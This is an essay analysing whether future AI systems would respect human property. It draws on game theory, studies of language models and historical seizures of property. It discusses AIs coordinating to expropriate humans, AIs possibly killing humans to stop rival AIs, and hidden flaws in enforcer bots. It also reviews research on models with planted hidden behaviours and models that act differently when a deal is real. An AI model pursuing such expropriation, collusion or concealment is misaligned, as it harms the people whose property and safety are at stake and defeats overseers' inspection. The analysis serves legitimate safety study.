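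Property law has often drawn finer distinctions than one between obsolete owners and everyone else. Under the English doctrine of coverture, a husband gained control of much of his wife's property. He had reason to want old men's savings protected, since he could expect to grow old, but he would never become a wife. Similarly, an AI will never become human, so it could want protection for obsolete AIs without wanting it for humans. Uncertainty about who will hold power later might still make it prefer a broad rule that covers both.

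The economist Bryan Caplan raised another objection to Hanson's hope in *The Age of Em*, a post on the blog Bet On It replying to Hanson about his book of the same name. Ems live through millennia in a single human year, so Caplan estimated that even if each generation had only a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance over a human year would be around 40 per cent. That figure matches a hundred generations, using the same arithmetic as for Filan's hundred AIs, except that the attempts come one after another. Hanson replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, which might last only a year or two. Caplan thought his objection still stood.

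Fast turnover brings each AI's own obsolescence closer, which strengthens its interest in protecting obsolete owners. But it also means that many more generations of AIs have to choose to protect humans, and one generation that chooses otherwise could ruin humans for good.

### AIs that expect to stay useful

Filan examined the argument's assumptions. One is that AI progress continues after humans are obsolete and produces new AIs rather than better versions of the old ones. An AI that could keep upgrading itself would never have to live on its savings.

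He thought upgrading would be easier for AIs than for people. Developers can log an AI's training data and inspect its artificial neurons, and they could design it from the start to accept improvements. The human brain did not evolve to accept such improvements, and copying it onto a computer would not change its design. Filan called this very speculative, because so far developers have mostly made their models bigger and more confusing.

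Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too. If they could, they would be able to sell their labor and would no longer be the people his argument is about, who live only off what they own. If upgrades worked for nobody, every AI would face obsolescence and his argument would hold. Humans are in danger in the case Filan described, where upgrades can keep AIs useful but not humans.

Even then, an AI might not be able to count on an upgrade. Building a new model from scratch could be cheaper than improving an old one, in which case employers would not pay for the upgrade and the old AI might not be able to afford it. An AI might also prefer to keep its savings and stay as it is if an upgrade would change what it wants.

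Progress could also end. Filan could imagine AIs eventually getting every possible improvement out of each atom of matter, though he found it plausible that newer AIs would keep overtaking older ones after humans had become obsolete. Assadi thought an AI could lose its job even after basic science was finished. He attributed much of the past century's growth to things like better ways of running large companies, and thought the best kind of company might keep changing. Fashions might keep changing too, and the AIs best at making Silly Bandz, the animal-shaped rubber bracelets that were a craze when he was twelve, might not be best at making whatever children want next.

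But changes in fashion threaten an AI less than progress does. An AI that has fallen out of fashion may come back into it, and a versatile one could learn to make the new bracelets. Either would have less reason to fear decades of living on its savings than an AI whose successors do everything better.

Assadi also suggested that AIs might choose to work for a time and then retire on their wealth. AIs that expected to retire would have the same interest in protecting idle owners, even if AI stopped improving. Filan doubted that developers would build workers who wanted to stop. Assadi pointed to startup founders who work extremely hard because they look forward to sailing round the world on a yacht, but he said he had no idea whether AIs would want anything similar and did not base his argument on it.

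### What the weaker AIs could refuse

Some AIs may be certain that nobody will ever overtake them. Assadi's second version of the argument applies to these AIs and says that robbing humans would lead weaker AIs to strike or demand higher wages. In the AXRP example, the best AIs do 60 per cent of the work and weaker ones do the rest.

If the best AIs took human property, weaker AIs might fear for their own savings and require higher wages to make up for the risk. Suppose the weaker AIs earn 40 a year in total and human property yields 5 a year. The robbery stops being worthwhile if those wages rise by more than 12.5 per cent. If the weaker AIs save a quarter of their pay and come to see a 20 per cent chance of losing those savings, their pay is worth 5 per cent less to them, and a raise of slightly more than 5 per cent would make up the difference. The best AIs would then pay about 2 more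 a year in wages and still gain about 3. The whole gain would disappear only if the weaker AIs saw about a 44 per cent chance of losing their savings, or about 10 per cent if human property yielded only 1 a year.

Even these figures may overstate the weaker AIs' bargaining power. An AI cannot protect its savings by turning down a job, because they are equally at risk whoever employs it. If it needs wages to pay for the computers it runs on, it cannot stay out of work for long. AIs that work mainly to save are the most likely to work less, because saving has become less worthwhile.

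Filan objected that the best AIs could run copies of themselves on the weaker ones' hardware, and Assadi answered that the weak AIs could wreck it first. They then disagreed about how well owners guard computers. Filan expected owners to take more care as computers became more valuable. Assadi thought the average effort per computer had fallen as machines became cheaper to replace. He had often dropped his own computer, but nobody would have let him drop a Mark 1, which dated from when computers filled locked rooms.

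Filan also doubted that a model like Claude could destroy itself. Assadi agreed, but said that millions of AIs with jobs and bank accounts would have a strong motive to learn how, because the threat would help them bargain. They also discussed whether small models would always have a place in the economy. Filan suggested that the largest model is often the best choice because it finishes sooner, but accepted that some tasks suit tiny models.

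Copying does not remove the fear of obsolescence, though. If the best AIs replaced all the others with copies of themselves, one better model could make them all obsolete at once. Hanson expects milder concentration among ems, with a few clans, each made up of copies of one person, slowly gaining a larger share of jobs and capital. Members of a clan might have nothing to fear from one another, but they would still depend on whoever came after them. If they refused to build better AIs and stopped everyone else from doing so, the argument from obsolescence would no longer restrain them.

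### Why each generation pays the one before

Economists study similar arrangements with overlapping generations models, in which agents with limited lives arrive one after another and each shares part of its life with the next. An agent near the end of its career has little future reward to lose, which could lead it to stop cooperating and its partners to stop even earlier. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that belonging to an organisation that outlives its members changes their incentives and produces more cooperation than a static model would predict. Applying the theory to careers, he found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. A junior accepts them because new juniors will do them for her once she is senior.

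In Assadi's argument, working AIs are the juniors and obsolete owners are the seniors. Each working generation honours its elders' claims to rent, interest and dividends because the next generation will punish it if it doesn't. This doesn't require gratitude, and the next generation has its own incentive to punish cheating because it keeps whatever it takes.

Kandori (1992) proved a much more general result in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*. Such players can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and the periods they share are long enough. This result is mixed for Assadi. As long as new generations kept arriving, AIs could sustain a rule that protected all obsolete owners, but they could also sustain one that protected only obsolete AIs. The theorem gives no reason to expect one rule over the other.

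### Two rules that can both last

In a simple example, each generation of AIs works for one period and lives on its property for the next. The current working generation produces 100, and its successors will produce 200. Obsolete AIs' property entitles them to 20 per cent of output, and humans' property entitles them to another 5 per cent. A generation that breaks the rule in force gets nothing from its successors.

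The working generation pays 20 to obsolete AIs and 5 to humans under the broad rule, "rob no obsolete owner", but only the 20 under the narrow rule, "rob no obsolete AI".

| What the working generation does | Keeps while working | Receives once obsolete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the broad rule | 75 | 40 | 115 |
| Follows the narrow rule | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Breaks the rule and robs everyone | 100 | 0 | 100 |

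Both rules can last. Under the broad rule, a generation that robbed only humans would gain 5 and later lose 40, while one that robbed everyone would gain 25 and later lose the same 40. Under the narrow rule, a generation that robbed obsolete AIs would gain 20 and later lose 40. So once each generation expects the next to enforce a rule, it does best to follow that rule.

But the narrow rule saves this generation 5, the next one 10, and so on. It also protects every AI that will ever be able to enforce it. Leaving humans out harms no AI, since none will ever need the protection that humans lose.

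The working generation would also accept the narrow rule in some conditions where it would reject the broad one, because the narrow rule costs less. Suppose progress slows, so that the next generation produces only 120. The working generation can then expect an income of 24 once it is obsolete. It would still pay 20 for the narrow rule to protect that income, but not 25 for the broad one. The result is the same if output doubles as before but the generation sees a 40 per cent chance of staying useful permanently, through upgrades or because progress stops, since its expected income from obsolescence is again 24.

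A large human share of output would have a similar effect. If output doubles and AIs have no chance of staying useful, the broad rule holds only while humans receive less than 20 per cent. Above that share, the working generation would do better to rob everyone and accept having nothing later.

In this example, both rules would fail if AIs knew which generation would be the last to work. That generation would never become obsolete, so it would gain by robbing its elders. The generation before it would expect to be robbed and so have no reason to spare its own elders, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation.

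The example makes both rules harder to sustain by assuming that robbery does not reduce output. If AIs stopped building factories because they feared robbery, each generation would lose more by breaking a rule. The example also assumes that AIs have a short old age. Real AIs might live on their savings indefinitely, which would increase both what workers owed their elders and what they could later lose.

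### How would later AIs read the robbery?

AIs that grow up under human property law would presumably start with something like the broad rule. If one generation robs humans but honours every AI's claims, it gains 5. It loses 40 if its successors treat the robbery as a breach, so the robbery is worthwhile only if the generation thinks the chance of this is below 12.5 per cent. In general, the threshold is *h*/(*ag*), where *h* is the human share of output, *a* is the share that goes to obsolete AIs, and *g* is the next generation's output divided by this one's. If humans received 1 per cent of output instead of 5, a 2.5 per cent chance of punishment would be enough to deter the robbers.

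Successor AIs might well see expropriating humans as a breach of property rights, because many humans got their property the same way the AIs did, by working and saving until more capable workers replaced them. That similarity weakens as the original savers die, because their heirs may never have worked. AIs that wanted an excuse to expropriate the heirs could declare that the law protects savings but not inheritances.

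Successors also have a selfish motive to condemn the robbers, because the robbers' property is worth 40 to them. The motive is stronger if the robbers kept the human land and planned to live off it, because later AIs would then pay rent to the robbers and save nothing from the robbery. A generation that robs humans therefore gives its successors a convenient pretext for taking its property.

However, the successors also have to consider how the third generation will judge them. If output doubles again, they can expect 80 from the third generation once they are obsolete. They gain 40 by taking the robbers' property, but lose 80 if the third generation considers that a fresh robbery. They will therefore punish the robbers only if they think the chance of being condemned for it is below half. The third generation's judgment depends in the same way on what it expects of the fourth. No generation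 can decide alone how the robbery is interpreted, so each has to guess which interpretation the others will find natural.

Poor information about the past makes this harder, because an AI that sees only that somebody took an elder's property cannot tell whether it was a punishment or a crime. Yoon (2001) showed in *An Anti-folk Theorem in Overlapping Generations Games with Limited Observability* that in certain kinds of game, cooperation breaks down if newcomers can observe only recent history. *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (1998) reached a similar result for payments to the old. Agents who know little about the past can sustain these payments by acting partly at random, but if their preferences vary even slightly, the old receive nothing. AIs might keep far better records than the agents in these models, but even if they knew exactly who took what from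 whom, they would still have to agree on whether taking it from humans was a breach.

The two rules also differ in how easily AIs could return to them. If one generation robbed humans and its successors did not punish it, every later AI would have seen the narrow rule applied. To restore the broad rule, AIs would have to give back property that they could keep without penalty. Caplan's arithmetic is most troubling here, because the broad rule has to hold in every generation and a single failure could end it.

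Even if AIs respected human property for fifty years, their behaviour would not show which rule they were following. They might all believe in protecting obsolete owners. Or they might all be indifferent to humans, but each put the chance that its successors would object to robbing humans at 15 per cent, just high enough to make robbery unprofitable. In that case, a slight change in what AIs expected of one another would be enough for them to start taking human property.

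## Do AIs need a record of good behaviour to trust one another?

If fifty years of good conduct cannot show which rule an AI follows, other AIs will want a better way to find out. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to read one another's minds, or to make their own minds readable, so they would learn little more from a record of robbing humans.

*If Anyone Builds It* also suggests that two AIs could oversee the construction of a third that both trust to represent their joint interests. This might take a lot of work, but Yudkowsky and Soares think guaranteed deals would open up enough new opportunities to make it worthwhile.

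### Why rational parties fail to make deals

Fighting destroys things, so two rational parties should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting, as Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two AIs claim the same land, worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a fight, and a fight would do 10 worth of damage to each. Each can expect 40 from a fight, so any division that gives each more than 40 is better for both than fighting.

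Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, and a motive to lie about it. If the first AI has secretly raised its chance of winning to 80 per cent, it expects 70 from a fight and will refuse an even split. It can announce its strength, but a weak AI would make the same announcement to get a better deal. Guive Assadi adds that proving the claim might reveal the secret that makes the AI strong.

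The other reason is the commitment problem. Suppose two AIs are equally likely to win a fight today, but everyone knows that the first AI's chance will rise to 80 per cent next year. It can promise to keep to an even split, but next year it could demand 70, and the second AI would do no better by fighting. If most of the land's value lies in the future, the second AI is better off fighting now for 40 than waiting for 30. Fearon also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, but Powell (2006) argues that these are commitment problems too.

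A good record helps with both problems. It is evidence of what an AI is like, and it gives the AI a reason to keep its promises if breaking them would lose it business. Mind reading could replace the record as evidence, but it would solve the commitment problem only if the inspector could also see what the AI would do later and be sure that nobody would alter it in the meantime.

### Programs that read each other

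Computer scientists have worked out what perfect inspection would make possible. Suppose two AIs meet once, and each must decide whether to raid the other's data centre. If neither raids, each gains 2. If only one raids, it gains 3 and the victim loses 1. If both raid, neither gains anything. Each does better by raiding, whatever the other does, so both raid and gain nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A good reputation can't help here because the AIs have no past or future dealings.

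*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) changes the game by having each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose both AIs submit a program that doesn't raid if the other program is identical to it, and raids otherwise. Each AI then gains 2. An AI that submitted anything else would be raided and gain at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch. Each can therefore trust the other not to raid, even if both recently robbed humans.

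Requiring identical text is fragile, because one extra space would prevent cooperation. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, instead designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will. Such a program can cooperate with one written quite differently, and it never cooperates with one that defects. Two such programs can also cooperate with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that this looks like an infinite regress, since each must first prove something about the other, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they can find the proofs.

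Tennenholtz also proved a more general result. With any number of players, programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could force it down to. AIs could therefore sustain an agreement to rob only humans, because they could force humans down to nothing. But they could also sustain an agreement to rob nobody, with every program set to punish an AI that broke it. Those programs could include Katja Grace's promise to side with the victim. Reading each other's programs would make either agreement credible, but AIs would still have to choose between them, so the result helps the outgroup reply less than it first appears to.

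AIs would still find it easier to change from one agreement to another, because they could exchange drafts and check that everyone had adopted the new version. Assadi accepts that AIs with no coordination problems would have no reason to preserve property rights, since those rights exist to solve such problems.

### Assadi's doubts

Assadi thinks AIs will coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. He compares neural networks to biological brains rather than to software that can be formally verified. He doubts that AIs would gain a clear advantage over humans by sharing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, because human brains can be scanned too. But in the AXRP interview, he agreed that researchers can already study an AI's internals better than neuroscientists can study a person's, which makes the comparison with brain scans less convincing.

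He calls a jointly built enforcer a "treaty bot". Suppose a strong AI and a weak AI share a mine and build a treaty bot to shut down whichever of them cheats. The strong AI might hide a flaw that lets it switch the bot off, and the weak AI might not be skilled enough to find the flaw. Treaty bots would therefore work best between AIs of similar ability. A weak AI would still have to judge a strong AI partly by how the strong AI had treated others.

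Inspection can also go out of date. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that a party may modify its code after the other has inspected it. To rule this out, an AI's partners would have to keep watching it or control the computers it runs on.

Letting a partner see everything can also be dangerous. According to earlier theory summarised in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), being able to simulate another agent can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also make new threats possible and leave the parties worse off. An AI that could simulate its partner might discover the smallest offer the partner would accept. AIs might avoid this by disclosing information only under agreed conditions.

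Assadi asked Filan what the point of merging two minds would be. The closest thing he knew of was averaging the weights of two models of the same size, and he didn't think any commercial products used it. Even if merging spared AIs the losses from competing, each would first have to check that the new mind would have the goals the other had promised, which is as hard as checking a treaty bot.

### How much would they have to see?

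AIs may not need to understand each other completely. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, studied the prisoner's dilemma with eight programs that received only imperfect information about their opponents. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. They also varied the programs' caution. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperated only if it assigned a probability of at least 80 per cent to facing an opponent it would be willing to cooperate with.

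At that level of caution, mutual defection was the only stable outcome when the picture removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs with a caution of 0.5 needed only 7 or 14 per cent, depending on the kind of picture they received, while programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. These sharp thresholds depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but without a single threshold.

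What other AIs can't see about an AI can matter more than how much they can see. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other sees, the game has the same stable outcomes as one in which neither player can read the other. If an AI behaves perfectly in a thousand trial deals but can tell when a deal is real and worth a trillion dollars, its record in the trials is no evidence of what it will do in the real one.

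Past conduct may provide evidence that inspection can't. An AI that could have profited from robbing humans and didn't has passed a test with real stakes, which its partners could hardly have staged. But if it held back only because it feared other AIs, its restraint is weak evidence of how it would treat a partner that nobody was protecting.

### What language models do with each other's code

Present AIs can already play a simple version of these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could understand such programs. They showed the models 239 programs for playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate ten times in a row with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and disguised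 the programs' names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code. It made these errors on short programs, which are far simpler than neural networks.

The researchers then had copies of another model, Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. They told some copies to maximise their score, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. Each copy wrote ten programs and could see its opponent's previous one before writing the next. During play, each program could also read the opposing program. Only the copies told to deceive when it helped often used feints, but they did not do much better than their opponents.

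The programs read their opponents' code most in the first game, then relied more on how the opponent had behaved. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models soon found that simple reciprocity worked almost as well as anything more complicated. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, where analysing code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it.

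These results give Assadi some support, because players with complete access to each other's code still relied on past behaviour. But Kimi-K2 faced the same opponent repeatedly, which made past behaviour unusually informative. An AI considering a single large deal with a stranger would have more reason to read the code.

Records work less well when partners keep changing. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, play four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to defect. They scored the results from 0, where everyone defects, to 100, where everyone cooperates.

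| What the models could use | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 |
| The partner's record | 32 |
| The partner's record and those of its earlier partners | 23 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 |
| A mediator that decides for those who delegate to it | 70 |
| Contracts that pay or charge players for what they do | 80 |

The mediator resembles a treaty bot. The models proposed designs for it and voted on them, and everyone could see what it would do in every situation. But the researchers guaranteed that mediators and contracts worked as described, which AIs outside a laboratory would have to verify. The experiment therefore shows how useful verified agreements would be, but not whether AIs could verify them.

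The models used a partner's record to punish defection, but hardly to build trust. When they could see a partner's history, they defected between 80 and 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

Two other experiments suggest that enforcement matters. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues found in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) that language models cooperated better when they could negotiate enforceable contracts than when they could only trade. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), models broke their contracts when it was convenient. Newer models may do better, but these models could not have relied on one another's promises alone.

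### Can anyone read a model's intentions?

Reading a short program is much easier than reading the network that wrote it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested how well an AI investigator could find out what another model was hiding. They trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses, and was counted as successful if any of them was right.

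It succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time by chatting with the models, and 58 per cent with the best tool, which used another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that looked inside the network did worse than the best tool. The results depended heavily on how the researchers had created the hidden behaviour. The best tool succeeded 87 per cent of the time on some models that had learned their behaviour by reading documents about it, but it was hardly better than chatting on models that had learned from example conversations and had the strongest training against confessing.

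In a smaller, more successful experiment, described in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave two models hidden aims, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand or arguing that the planets move in epicycles. They found internal signals that were about 5 to 22 times stronger when the models pursued these aims. Suppressing the signals reduced the hidden behaviour from 100 per cent of the test answers to none. But the researchers had planted the aims themselves and knew which questions would bring them out. An AI inspecting another AI it doesn't know would have to work without knowing its aims or which questions would reveal them.

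Aims that develop naturally may also be harder to find than planted ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results with planted behaviours can vary widely with the training method and may not carry over to natural ones. To trust a partner with its property, an AI would also have to rule out every plan to cheat it, not just find one oddity. By 2100, inspectors will presumably be far better than Claude Haiku 4.5, but the minds they inspect may also be far more complicated.

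### What partial verification would do

If AIs could inspect one another, but only imperfectly, a record of good behaviour would matter less but still be useful. Suppose one AI in ten would cheat a partner, and that all of the cheats and half of the honest AIs helped to rob humans. Inspection catches some of the cheats and never accuses an honest AI. The table shows the chance that an AI that passes inspection is a cheat.

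| Share of cheats that inspection catches | If its record is unknown | If it robbed humans | Extra expected loss on a deal worth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 58% | 4.5% | 8.5% | 4.1 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |

If inspection caught 58 per cent of cheats, a record of robbing humans would still harm an AI about half as much as it would with no inspection. If inspection caught 99 per cent, the harm would almost disappear. It would also disappear if every AI had joined in the robbery, because AIs could no longer use the record to tell honest AIs from cheats. The risk of a bad reputation is therefore most likely to deter AIs when only some of them are considering robbing humans and they cannot inspect one another well.

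However, the precedent argument depends on what AIs expect of one another as well as on reputation. An honest AI might still join a robbery because it expects the others to do so. Inspection could reveal this, but each AI's plans would depend on what it expected of the others. A robbery of humans could change all these expectations at once, even if nobody had misjudged anyone's character. To make their property safe again, AIs would need a binding agreement that covered enough of them to stop any coalition.

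Future AIs are probably the best reason to think that precedents would still matter among AIs that could inspect one another's minds well. An AI that expects to live on its savings one day has to worry about successors that it can't inspect because they don't exist yet, and they will learn from what earlier AIs did. Today's AIs could try to control how their successors are designed, or leave a treaty bot behind to restrain them, but the bot would have to withstand AIs more capable than the ones that built it.

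The most awkward case for humans is one in which AIs can verify each other but humans can't verify AIs. AIs would then have little need for a good record to win one another's trust, while humans would still have only that record to judge them by. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could help build a treaty bot, because humans could neither design a trustworthy mind nor recognise a design that would cheat them. Humans could hire AIs to check the design, but they would then have to trust the checkers. Hiring several rival AIs would help only if they didn't collude.

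Humans would also be the only owners whose promises AIs could not check. Filan suggested in the interview that early AIs might want to kill humans mainly because humans could build rival AIs or interfere with their plans. If AIs could credibly promise not to do this and humans could not, AIs would have a new reason to take computers and factories from humans, even if they respected one another's property. Humans who owned only shares and houses would be less of a threat, so AIs would need their promises less.

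However, if it takes great skill to read an AI's mind, the weakest AIs would be unable to read the strongest. The weaker AIs would have to judge the strongest by their conduct, as humans would, and how the strongest had treated humans would be some of the best evidence. Strong AIs that robbed humans might then still trust one another, but have to pay weaker AIs more to work for them or lend to them.

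## What happened to other owners when states seized the property of one group?

If some AIs expropriated humans, weaker AIs might charge the expropriators more for work and loans, or they might carry on as before. Game theory can't determine which, because that depends on what bystanders conclude from the seizure. Human owners have often seen a state seize another group's property, and in several cases researchers have worked out what those owners did next.

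### The monks and their neighbours

Between 1536 and 1540, the English Parliament transferred everything the monasteries owned to King Henry VIII. England and Wales had 825 monasteries, which together with the cathedrals and parish churches held about a third of the land. *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries* (Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer, 2015) traces what happened to the monastic land over the next three centuries.

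Monks and nuns are probably the closest historical match for the humans of 2100. They lived largely on rents from land that other people farmed, and they were easy to tell apart from other landowners. The king's officials had already listed their property, manor by manor, in a survey, the Valor Ecclesiasticus. Many religious houses surrendered peacefully, and the Crown paid the monks and nuns pensions. In 1536, tens of thousands of people in the north joined the Pilgrimage of Grace, a rising partly meant to save the monasteries, but the king put it down.

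Other landowners mostly saw an opportunity to buy. Henry VIII needed money for a war with France, so he sold the monasteries' land, usually at a fixed price of twenty years' income. Buyers often included bailiffs and stewards who had worked for the monasteries. In Devon, the number of land sales tripled in the years immediately after the seizure, known as the Dissolution.

That price gives a rough idea of how safe the buyers felt. A buyer who paid twenty years' income for a manor and faced a 5 per cent chance each year of losing it would, on average, hold it for about twenty years and just get his money back. So buyers must have thought the yearly risk was well below 5 per cent, unless they expected their income from the land to rise steeply.

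The seizure also seems to have been good for the places where it happened. Heldring and colleagues compared about 15,000 parishes and found that those where monasteries had owned land were later 35 per cent more likely to be home to gentry, commercial landowners who ranked below the great lords. Their workforce was 15 per cent less agricultural, and they were one percentage point more likely to have industrialised, which is a lot when the average was 4 per cent. Heldring and colleagues attribute this to how the monasteries had held their land. The law had stopped them from selling it, and relatively few of their tenants had the right to stay for ever at a fixed rent. Once the land was on the market, people who could use it better could buy it and profit from improving it.

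Robbing rentiers can therefore raise output, whereas the earlier break-even calculations assumed that it would not. But Parliament could have let monasteries sell their land without taking it from them, and robbing humans who already trade freely with AIs would bring no similar gain. The study also compares English parishes with one another, so it would not show any small drop in investment that the Dissolution caused among landowners all over England.

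Seizures in England also spread to new groups of owners, both before and after 1540. Earlier rulers had closed priories that depended on French monasteries, and in the 1520s Cardinal Wolsey dissolved some twenty English houses to pay for a college and a school. In 1547 the Crown took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead. Later, ordinary Catholics faced arbitrary seizures, higher taxes and exclusion from Parliament. Heldring and colleagues cite case studies suggesting that this severely weakened their incentive to invest. A squire who bought monastic land in 1540 was right to think that he wouldn't be treated as a monk, but his Catholic grandson could still lose the estate.

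The seizure of monastic land in England proved harder to reverse than to extend. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she had to let the buyers keep the land. AIs that regretted taking humans' property might also struggle to return it once it had spread among many new owners.

### Seizures that reassured the ruler's allies

Albertus and Menaldo (2012) found in *If You're Against Them You're With Us* that large-scale expropriation helped Latin American dictators stay in power. If the precedent argument applied to dictators, seizing one group's property would instead have alarmed their own supporters and weakened their position.

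A new dictator's backers don't know whether he will stay loyal to them or make a deal with the old elite. *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation*, an appendix to the article, shows how seizing the elite's property can reassure the backers. A loyal ruler loses little by ruining the elite because he plans to rely on his backers anyway, while a disloyal ruler loses more because he wants the elite as an alternative source of support.

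Suppose a ruler can extract 60 units of wealth from the elite, and his backers will attempt a coup, with an even chance of success, if he leaves the elite alone. A disloyal ruler who spares the elite keeps the 60 for himself if he survives, so he expects 30. He will rob the elite only if losing its support costs him less than 30. A loyal ruler who spares the elite splits the 60 with his backers and faces the same coup, so he expects only 15. He will rob the elite if doing so costs him less than 45. If robbing the elite would cost the loyal ruler 20 and the disloyal one 40, only the loyal one will do it, so his backers can trust him afterwards.

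Seizing the elite's property doesn't signal a ruler's loyalty if it would harm rulers so much that even loyal ones avoid it. It also fails as a signal if a coup is so likely to succeed that disloyal rulers seize the property too, to look loyal.

A similar signal could work among AIs. In the coalition models, a strong AI with human allies could sometimes turn on its AI partners. If it robbed humans, it would lose those allies, and its partners might feel safer. But this would prove its loyalty only if the humans were worth having as allies, because an AI that robbed powerless humans would give up nothing.

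Rulers can also use what they take to buy off people who might resist. *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* examines fifteen thousand land expropriations under Peru's military government between 1968 and 1980, which destroyed the traditional elite. The land went to "middle-class" rural labourers, who were best able to organise resistance if the reform left them out. The strongest AIs could likewise give some of the human property to weaker AIs that might otherwise strike.

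These studies measure whether rulers kept their allies, which tests only part of the precedent argument. A dictator can stay in power for decades even after property owners have stopped investing.

### Whose broken contract frightens whom

Foreign investment gives more direct evidence about fear, because frightened companies can take their money elsewhere. In *The Shield of Nationality* (2015), the political scientist Rachel Wellhausen counted at least 150 nationalisations of foreign investments between 1990 and 2013, and well over 550 public lawsuits by foreign investors against governments. She found that when companies from one country sue a government, investment from that country falls significantly over the next several years, but investment from other countries does not change significantly.

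She attributes this to companies from the same country sharing treaties, diplomats and a history with the government they are dealing with. If Ukraine cheats one American company, other American companies learn much more about their own prospects than German ones do. Companies in the same industry don't share risks this way, because a firm can gain from its competitor's loss.

Even governments with similar grievances often fail to act together. In 2012, the United States suspended Argentina's trade benefits because it had not paid $300 million it owed two American companies. Later that year, Argentina nationalised a Spanish-owned energy company, and Spain stopped importing Argentine biodiesel, a trade worth about $1 billion the year before. Neither the United States nor Spain publicly took up the other's case. The European Union passed a non-binding resolution. Within months, Argentina and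 the nationalised company were looking for new investors in Britain and elsewhere.

Wellhausen's *Foreign Firms and Their Diplomats in Ukraine* describes larger losses. Ukraine broke contracts with twelve American companies between 1997 and 1999, then refused for ten years to reimburse a US government insurer for a $17.7 million claim. By one estimate, this cost Ukraine up to $1 billion in American investment over a decade, more than fifty times the unpaid claim. Yet investors from other countries kept arriving, and the total stock of foreign investment grew quickly.

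This is some of the best evidence for the outgroup reply. Experienced investors with a lot of money at stake watched a government cheat others and stayed because they thought they were in a different category. An AI might feel even safer watching humans be robbed, since humans and AIs differ much more than American and German companies do.

But a German company in Ukraine also has the German government behind it. An AI would have only other AIs to protect it, and some of those would be the ones taking property. Most of these governments also broke particular contracts and left other companies from the victims' countries in business. A government that took everything Americans owned in a single year might have alarmed German owners too.

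Wellhausen also found that governments break more contracts when their foreign investors come from many different countries, because each group then matters less. Moldova, whose investors came from few countries, broke few contracts, while Romania, whose investors came from many, had several prominent disputes. This complicates Katja Grace's view that humans would be safer among a great variety of robots and human-robot mixtures. Variety may blur the line between humans and AIs, but if each kind of owner pays attention only to what happens to its own kind, variety also makes it easier to seize the property of any one kind.

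### Insecure minorities in secure economies

If seizing a minority's property made all owners feel less secure, countries that did it should look risky to investors. Lawson-Remer (2011), in *Security of Property Rights for Whom?*, tested this with an index of how badly each country's ethnic and cultural minorities suffered from forced resettlement and loss of land. She compared it with two indices of property security that mainly reflect the risks to investors and domestic elites.

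Across 83 countries, the two investor indices largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Neither correlated significantly with any of three versions of the minority index (correlations ranged from −0.04 to −0.14). Countries where investors' property was insecure were much poorer in 2005, but those where minorities' property was insecure were not detectably poorer. Lawson-Remer suggests that an economy can grow when land passes from marginal groups to people with more capital and know-how. AIs might make the same argument for taking land from humans.

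She describes the investor and minority indices as unrelated, which is slightly too strong. All the correlations are negative, as the precedent argument would predict, and one of them, −0.16 in a second sample of 89 countries, was just large enough to be significant. The minority index is also crude. It relies on experts' scores, and a country with no recorded minorities gets the same score as one that treats its minorities well, even if its government seizes property from everyone. Dispossessed minorities often held land by custom, without papers that a bank or stock exchange would recognise. A seizure of listed shares and mortgaged houses would affect other owners' property more directly.

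Two well-known cases fit the general pattern. In the nineteenth century, the United States seized the eastern homelands of about 100,000 Native Americans while its settlers' titles stayed secure. Assadi argues, though, that the broken treaties made other tribes harder to negotiate with and worsened the wars that followed. The Nazi government stripped Germany's Jews of their property while other Germans bought their businesses cheaply, but it fell too soon for us to know how long those buyers' property would have been safe.

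### Zimbabwe's farms

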